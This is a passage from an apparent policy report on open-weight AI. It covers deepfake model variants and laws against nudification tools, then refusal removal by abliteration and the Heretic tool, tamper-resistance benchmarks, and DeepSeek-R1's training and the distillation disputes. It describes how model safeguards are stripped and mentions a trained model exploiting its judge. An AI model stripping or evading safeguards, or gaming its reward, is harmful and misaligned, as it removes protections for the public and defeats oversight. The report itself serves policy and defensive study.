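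Users can also teach a model what its developer filtered out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern in research on text models, where filtering out a whole field of science lasts better than filtering out toxic language. Neither group tested nudity, but it seems closer to the simple kind, because an image model has already learned a great deal about bodies and needs relatively few examples to learn the rest.

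Developers have also tried "unlearning", training a finished model to lose an ability. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

Filtering may still be worthwhile, because it makes misuse harder for people who don't modify the model. But outsiders have had trouble checking whether it works. In Britain, making an illegal image of a child is a crime even when done to test a model. The government is introducing a way for authorised bodies such as the IWF to carry out these tests.

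### Hosts and payment companies

When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face already prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent, but it still hosted nearly 200 of the deepfake variants they found. Civitai's looser rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with innocent pictures.

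Civitai enforced its rule against photorealistic depictions of children much more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic children. Hosts can evidently keep a category of model off their sites if they try, but such models still circulate elsewhere, including the 202 on the dark-web forum.

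Payment companies had more influence over Civitai than its critics did. In May 2025, after losing its card processor, the site banned models of real people to meet the conditions of processors that might replace it. Within months, users had reposted thousands of the removed models elsewhere. Still, the ban ended easy access on the largest known host, which probably reduced casual use.

App stores have similar power over hosted products. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind these images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store. Such a threat matters to a company that sells an app, but it doesn't affect someone running an adapter at home.

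### Laws against the tools

Most earlier laws dealt with the images rather than the tools used to make them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, but no US federal law explicitly bans nudify apps. Britain and the European Union now have rules about the tools as well.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A separate offence covers nudification tools. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists making, adapting and supplying such a tool as crimes, but not possessing one.

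Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that a generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which appears broad enough to include an adapter. The offence concerning children applies to things made or adapted for the purpose, so it would probably cover a specialised fine-tune but not ordinary Stable Diffusion. Police could therefore act against someone who has an adapter without first proving that they used it. The police would still have to find the adapter, and the IWF notes that adapters are small, work offline and are easy to share through encrypted channels.

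The EU's ban, an addition to its AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generates child sexual abuse material (text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

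Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. The developer of an open-weight model, unlike the operator of a hosted service, cannot keep such safeguards running. Other provisions of the AI Act cover people who modify models more generally.

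On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban will probably have its earliest effect on these companies' services, since most customers find nudify services through app stores, search results and advertisements. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. It is too early to tell whether the ban has reduced the number of images.

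## Refusal removal: from research finding to automated tool

Developers train most chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a language model could determine whether it refused, and that models became much more willing to answer without that part, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Hobbyists turned the finding into a practice called abliteration. In late 2025 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates it.

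People had been removing refusals by fine-tuning since at least 2023. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used an adapter to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Abliteration is usually even cheaper because it requires no further training.

### From six scripts to one tool

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found at least 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face by July 2025. The makers of 180 of them said which script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. A few programmers had written the code and everyone else reused it. But removing refusals still took a working knowledge of how language models operate internally, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs.

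Heretic did away with that requirement. The Financial Times used it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann told the newspaper he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

In the 22 months before Heretic appeared, people published about 89 newly modified models a month. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Heretic's users were also more likely to publish again. About 49% of them published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning.

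The tool probably explains most but not all of this increase. Heretic accounted for about 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced around 155 a month, also well above 89. Some of those may be Heretic models whose makers didn't mention the tool, and a 22-month average doesn't show any growth that was already under way.

### Producers, repackagers and applications

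10a Labs traced how modified models get from the people who make them to the people who use them. Its staff searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original models, whose makers had removed the refusals themselves, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, mostly in formats suited to ordinary computers, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown.

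Modified models and their compressed copies tend to come from different people. Only 24% of the 1,055 producers of modified models also published compressed copies. Most producers (61%) uploaded a single model, whereas three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from other users, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Another converts models of every kind, and modified ones make up only 6% of its more than 26,000 uploads.

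Software developers then build the copies into applications. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140–188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs links the faster growth instead to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which had made it much easier to add a compressed model to an application. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, while 14% mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use a single family of fine-tunes offered through Ollama, although thousands of others were available.

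If this is right, the number of applications depended more on how easily developers could run a modified model than on how many such models existed. But the evidence is mainly timing, and AI coding assistants also improved in 2025. Applications built on unmodified models may have multiplied just as fast, but 10a Labs did not compare them with these projects.

Download figures don't clearly support the argument either. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed copies made up 47.5% of the modified models but only 10.1% of downloads. The 10.1% figure is probably too low, because the account that 10a Labs ranks as the largest repackager received 21.5% of the downloads. The figure also leaves out downloads through Ollama's registry.

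The copies make popular models hard to remove. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one producer's 192 originals have about 1,800, more than nine each, while everyone else's average about two. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says that other copies of these models survive, but doesn't say for how many of the 936 this is true.

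Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting sites. In their tests, compressing the models did little to bring back refusals. Compressed copies answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions.

A host that deletes a popular original therefore removes only one of several copies. Acting against the few large repackagers would affect more of the supply, at least for a while, but their work is largely automated, so others could take it over.

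### Why the counts differ

Three studies have tried to count these models on Hugging Face.

| Study | Data up to | Total | Share that are compressed copies | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 75% | Any language model without effective safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | About half | Language models that match keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
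| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 66% | Models that GPT-5 judged to have had refusals removed, plus datasets |

All three totals consist mostly or largely of copies, so none of them is a count of distinct models. The researchers also searched in different ways. A keyword search misses models whose uploaders avoid the usual words, and it can include models that only play characters in stories. Lin and colleagues tried to find the missed models by mapping which models and datasets descended from which. They labelled a small set by hand and trained a neural network to infer from a model's relatives whether it had safeguards. They then tested a random sample of 84 models that the network had flagged as lacking safeguards, and confirmed that none had effective ones.

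The counts differ most on downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 per model, or about 179 million in total, while Sokhansanj counted 43 million. The larger total is higher mainly because it includes base models, which were never trained to refuse. Five of these, including Mistral 7B and GPT-J, account for about 50 million downloads. Two chat models released by Mistral itself account for another 23 million. About 40% of the 179 million downloads were therefore of models that no outsider had modified.

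Including them makes sense for assessing which models a criminal could use, but the total is much too high as a measure of how far refusal removal has spread. Sokhansanj's 43 million downloads are only slightly more than the 38 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. 10a Labs' percentages imply only about 800 original Heretic models by early March 2026, about two months earlier. Weidmann may be counting compressed copies too.

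### What people do with modified models

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as legitimate, although 16% of the applications process documents and 37% are general chatbots. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 applications from GitHub. They considered most of these benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Much of the difference between 25% and 6% probably comes from different definitions of malicious and different choices of projects. Most of the applications also seem to be small. The 1,643 average about seven stars each, a star being GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

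Sexual content is a more common purpose than crime. Among the models Lin and colleagues identified, 3,446 had descriptions or tags that mentioned sexual or similar role-play and 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Of 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, 37 offered such role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the role-play sites had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported prompts on it that involved child sexual abuse. Its operator had renamed the models, so customers couldn't easily tell they were modified open models. Nearly half of the 52 applications used at least one model whose licence prohibited commercial use.

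Criminals have built paid services on open models as well. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications. The best known was WormGPT, whose seller said it ran on GPT-J. GPT-J is a base model and had no refusals to remove, so this service did not depend on refusal removal. In the other 12 listings, experienced users taught newcomers to build free replacements for services like WormGPT. That may reduce the sellers' income, but it also gives the same abilities to people who can't or won't pay, and nobody can cut them off by shutting down a service.

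More recent evidence is anecdotal. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bomb attack on Trump Tower. Neither account shows that a modified model contributed to a completed crime.

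It is also unclear how much these models help. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. But a model can comply without telling the user anything new. A 2026 study of abliterated models and terrorism in CTC Sentinel, a West Point journal, distinguishes compliance from uplift, which it defines as the difference between what a model provides and what a person could put together from public sources. This is marginal risk applied to a single answer. The Financial Times's modified Llama, for example, stated the lethal dose of a poison, but toxicology references give the same figure. Uplift is likely to be greater when a model does work for the user, such as writing and correcting code, and it should increase as open models improve.

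### Legitimate uses and the case for Heretic

Ordinary safeguards also block some harmless and useful requests. A nurse may ask about overdoses, a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer, and a security team may need to reproduce an attack to stop it. Lin and colleagues found 390 models that their makers advertised for medical advice or anatomy. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

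Hugging Face itself ran into this problem in 2026, when AI agents attacked the company and the safeguards of American models hampered its defence. It turned to a Chinese open model, Fortune (2026) reported. The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but it is a weaker argument for giving everyone models that never refuse, because a developer could instead give verified security teams a less restricted model.

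Weidmann calls the safeguards "censorship" and compares an AI model to a search engine. In Weidmann's view, criminals will use a model because they use tools, and Heretic only makes the model answer. Weidmann also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

The comparison with a search engine works for facts that are already public, but less well for a model that writes a program or encourages a plan. Hunter worried more about the encouragement than about the information itself. Some abliterated models responded to talk of building a bomb with cheerful approval, and Hunter feared the effect on someone with no other social contact. Weidmann's argument about power doesn't depend on the comparison, and even critics of abliteration may share that concern. Arditi, whose research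 made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

### Testing whether refusals can last

Developers could at least partly avoid this trade-off between access and safety if they could train refusals that survived modification. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how close they have come, using 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Other researchers had given five of these extra training to resist modification. The study modified each model in nine ways, mostly by forms of fine-tuning, but did not test abliteration.

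For each combination of model and method, software tried up to 40 variations. The team selected the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because a crude modification can produce a model that answers anything but is too damaged to be useful. In one case without the limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

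The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before it was modified, so some of the models started with fairly weak safeguards. A convincing answer may be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would help someone cause harm.

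The extra training helped little. All five models that had received it were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The most resistant one reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its general accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences themselves, none withstood a full-strength attack without a large loss of ability. Some worked against a deliberately weak attack, and one cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be useful against people who make little effort.

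They could also protect people who don't intend to remove safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without noticing, unless it tests them again afterwards.

The University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026), overstates how advanced the tested models were. Most had eight billion weights or fewer, far below the largest open models of 2026. But early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said that closed models may have similar weaknesses and that open models remain essential to research and accountability.

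Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the section on Evo 2 covers, is a different defence that aims to limit the dangerous knowledge in the model. If a model does have such knowledge, its developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals soon after release, and judge the risk of releasing it on that basis.

### What hosting platforms do

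Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not prohibit models just because someone has removed their refusals. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October it took down a modified copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another modified copy with a less explicit name. Other accounts were openly advertising models for offensive cybersecurity, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one copy.

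A rule about what a model is designed for has the same weakness as Civitai's old rules on deepfakes, because an uploader can often comply by changing the description. Enforcement has also relied on users' reports. In 2025 Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the models they identified carried Hugging Face's "not suitable for all audiences" warning, and they argued that hosts should look for such models themselves. Stricter moderation wouldn't stop a determined criminal, who can run Heretic at home. But Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, points out that what such a person can do alone is different from what a large public site offers to everyone.

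GitHub, which hosts Heretic, bans material that directly supports an active attack or malware campaign. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. Weidmann is working on ways to keep Heretic available in case large platforms restrict modified models.

Companies have also begun to sell access to these models. One company, which offers 144 AI models through its own service, commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model, and community accounts then published 73 repackaged copies. Another lets customers use modified models, including GLM-5.3, in a web browser, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Its co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. The company can cut off customers who misuse the service, but at launch it had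 no robust way to verify customers' identities.

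## DeepSeek-R1: which training know-how spread and which stayed private

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, a closed OpenAI model, on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its own training method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so other researchers could try it on models unrelated to R1.

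By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Nobody can count uses of its training method this way, but Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

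DeepSeek released R1, an earlier version called R1-Zero, and six smaller models distilled from R1. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of replication attempts, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted that DeepSeek had withheld its training data and many of its settings. The company filled some of these gaps in September 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

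| Part of the recipe | What DeepSeek has published | What it has kept |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The scoring formula, the rules for rewards and the order of the stages | |
| Settings | Values for the main stages of training | |
| Data | Counts by subject, and samples | Most of about 800,000 worked examples |
| Code | Software for running the model | Software for training it |
| Infrastructure | A description of the main components | The working system |

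The Nature version also gave the training cost for the first time. DeepSeek used 147,000 processor-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the roughly $6 million the company had spent on the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and doesn't appear to include earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

Even the fuller account leaves doubt about the training data. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek says amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper lists fewer than 90,000 with checkable answers. The explanation may be simple, such as a different set of questions for each model, but outsiders can't check it.

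### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Before R1, developers usually taught a model to reason by showing it solutions that people had written. DeepSeek instead let the model find its own solutions and rewarded the ones that ended in the right answer:

1. Choose a question whose answer software can check. In mathematics, the software compares the model's final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.
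2. Have the model attempt the question several times. DeepSeek used 16 attempts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.)
4. Compare each reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the better attempts and less likely to produce the worse ones. The formula limits how far a single update can move the model, and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

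The fourth step is the group-relative scoring that gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The score of an attempt is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four scores add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the correct one. The same calculation for other outcomes shows that a rare success counts for more than a common one:

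| Correct attempts out of four | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the question, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all*. The base model must therefore already be fairly good at guessing. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the chance falls to about 15%.

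Every word in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including words that led to a dead end. Kambhampati therefore doubts that the written reasoning reliably shows how the model reaches its answer. But the method needs no human solutions, and it takes less compute than PPO, an older technique that trains a second model of similar size to predict how each attempt will turn out.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it checked and revised its work more often. But the responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a large round of ordinary fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning.

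The approach depends on checking answers reliably. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software could not easily grade them. It also avoided using another model to judge reasoning tasks, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When DeepSeek did use a model to judge helpfulness, long training raised the judge's scores while performance on programming problems fell.

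### Who reproduced the method and who reproduced the performance

Within weeks of R1's release, researchers were publishing replications with different aims. Some repeated the reinforcement learning on a small model to see whether it worked. Others wanted a model that scored about as well as R1, and the quickest way to get one was to fine-tune an existing model on R1's solutions.

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known cheap test of the method. Its developers said they spent less than $30 training a Qwen model with three billion weights on a number puzzle, and that the model learned to check and correct its own attempts. The test reproduced this behaviour only on a very narrow task. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes a larger replication, which used a model with about seven billion weights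 and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, then the best result for an open replication of R1-Zero.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild all the stages of R1's training in public, and released a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems, most with two to four solutions generated by R1. Other groups used far less data. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked solutions in 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, or about seven chip-hours. Their original solutions came from Google's closed Gemini model, and they later made a second set with R1. The LIMO project used 817 examples, some of them from R1.

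The table compares several of these projects with DeepSeek's own experiments. Light-R1 and AM are further datasets of R1 solutions.

| Project | Size of model, in weights | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open replication of R1-Zero | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek's own test | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| s1 | 32 billion | 1,000 solutions from Gemini | 50–57% |
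| LIMO | 32 billion | 817 solutions from several sources | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 32 billion | 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| AM | 32 billion | 1.4 million examples | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | About 76,000 solutions, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| AM | 72 billion | 1.4 million examples | 76.5% |
| R1 | 671 billion | The full recipe | 79.8% |

The projects that came closest to R1's score trained their models on R1's outputs. They matched DeepSeek's distilled models and showed that its secret dataset was not needed to make them, but they did not repeat the process that produced R1. DeepSeek's test with a 32-billion-weight base model shows the difference between the two approaches most clearly. The model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's outputs instead.

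The scores also call for caution. Of the projects Zhang and colleagues compared, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data. They also found that questions from another popular mathematics test had leaked into several of the datasets. On the newer AIME 2025, Light-R1 scored 64.3% and LIMO 44.5%, well below their scores on AIME 2024. R1's score fell less, to 75%.

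### Why some know-how stayed private

Some training know-how is tacit. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, PPO did much worse at the usual default value of one setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning of that setting. A team that used the default could easily have concluded that PPO didn't work, and they could not have learned otherwise from a description of the algorithm.

Choosing a base model also took judgment. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed, so it moved to larger ones and advised other researchers to do the same. Yet when it later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own chat version. Size was evidently not the only thing that mattered. Outsiders learned much the same lesson from the replications, and spent much less to learn it than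 DeepSeek had.

Developers can write some of this knowledge down. DeepSeek reported that it had tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers, and that both approaches had failed. This may have saved others months of work. Teams replicating R1 published small discoveries too. Open-R1's team found that 94,000 of its problems made better training data than the full 220,000, probably because the rest were easier. For another dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, using a language model instead of fixed rules to check mathematical answers raised the share of examples kept from 25% to 73%.

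Unpublished data was a weaker barrier because anyone with R1's weights could generate new worked solutions. AM's collection soon held more examples than DeepSeek's. Good questions and reliable tests were harder to replace. For part of its programming data, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 contest problems, had a model write test cases for them, and checked those tests against correct and incorrect submissions.

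Computing power limits what people can learn from a published method. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 processors for about 198 hours, starting from a base model that few universities could afford to build. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a full run that cost $5.44 on one rented processor. Its code, settings, logs and every test answer are archived, so anyone can repeat the study for a few dollars. But knowledge of problems that appear only when hundreds of processors work on a very large model is likely to stay with the few teams that train one.

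DeepSeek could easily have posted its training code, and most likely kept it private for commercial reasons. Working code would save competitors more time than a paper does, and they could use it to train any model. DeepSeek still disclosed far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, welcomed the disclosure, partly because outsiders can't easily judge a system's risks if its developer shares little about how it was made.

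### How much post-training can add

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a model after its original training, such as fine-tuning it to use tools or having it choose among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how many times more computing the original training would have needed to achieve the same improvement. The figure was more than five for most techniques and more than twenty for some, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates relied on other people's published results and predate reasoning models like R1.

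DeepSeek offers a newer comparison, because it built both R1 and an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Competition programming (Codeforces rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

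The gains were largest where software could check the answers. Leaked test questions can't fully explain them, because V3 averaged 3.3 out of 15 on AIME 2025 and R1 averaged 11.3. R1's post-training cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of the base model, which is a larger share than Davidson and colleagues had found typical.

R1 also uses more computing to answer a question. On a set of 2024 contest problems, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. But the extra computing doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

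In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 36.4% for V3. A separate filtering system reduced R1's rate to 4.3%. Because that filter isn't part of the weights, DeepSeek advised companies that use open models to add similar ones.

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve older models, distilling it into ones that Meta and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, had released in 2024. The distilled version of an eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 50.4% on AIME, far above GPT-4o. Meta could not have measured this when it assessed the original Llama, because R1 did not yet exist. An assessment of an open-weight model can therefore become outdated when another developer releases a new model. The original developer can also make later improvements, as with GLM-5.3, whose cyber capability rose on an unchanged base model.

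### Distillation from closed models

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation gave a model ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge, though they thought better methods might do more. R1's distilled models show that better methods can. DeepSeek's dataset contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. Most of it was complete reasoning, and DeepSeek kept only reasoning examples with correct final answers. But imitation still worked best on a narrow kind of task. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o on the AIME math exam by 28.9% to 9.3% but lost to it on graduate-level science by 49.9% to 33.8%.

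Anyone was free to copy R1. American companies say that Chinese developers have used the same technique, training on another model's outputs, to copy closed models without permission. According to news reports in January 2025, OpenAI staff suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the Nature reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that the web pages used for its base model included many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose.

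Tunstall was not certain but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably didn't need OpenAI's outputs. The replications support this only in part, because those with the highest scores in the table learned from R1. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 existed, so DeepSeek's test with that model is better evidence that the method works by itself, though it can't show what DeepSeek used for R1.

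The accusations became more specific in February 2026. Just Security reported that OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

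| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges, but it could still have gained a lot from them, since LIMO achieved good results with 817 examples. The content of the requests may matter more than their number. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would supply a reward for tasks that have no checkable answer. DeepSeek's paper describes the lack of such a reward as a main limit of its method.

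Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The claims are detailed, but Anthropic published a summary rather than the underlying records. It also competes with the accused companies and has long supported limits on chip sales to China, which it says distillation further justifies.

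DeepSeek's denial to Nature concerned R1 and OpenAI and came five months before Anthropic's accusations, so it doesn't answer them. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends distillation more generally. The centre, which is not one of the accused parties, objects that American companies are treating a widely accepted technique as theft. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objects to fake accounts, broken terms of service and use from a country where it does not sell access.

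The company that receives the requests has difficulty telling the two apart. NPR (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared it to looking for needles in an enormous haystack. A single request for data analysis looks ordinary, and Anthropic says it recognises a campaign only when hundreds of accounts send thousands of variations. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with unrelated customers' requests.

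### How much capability distillation transfers

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The memorandum committed the government to sharing information with American developers and considering penalties. By July the Treasury Secretary was describing sanctions as "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios also wrote, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

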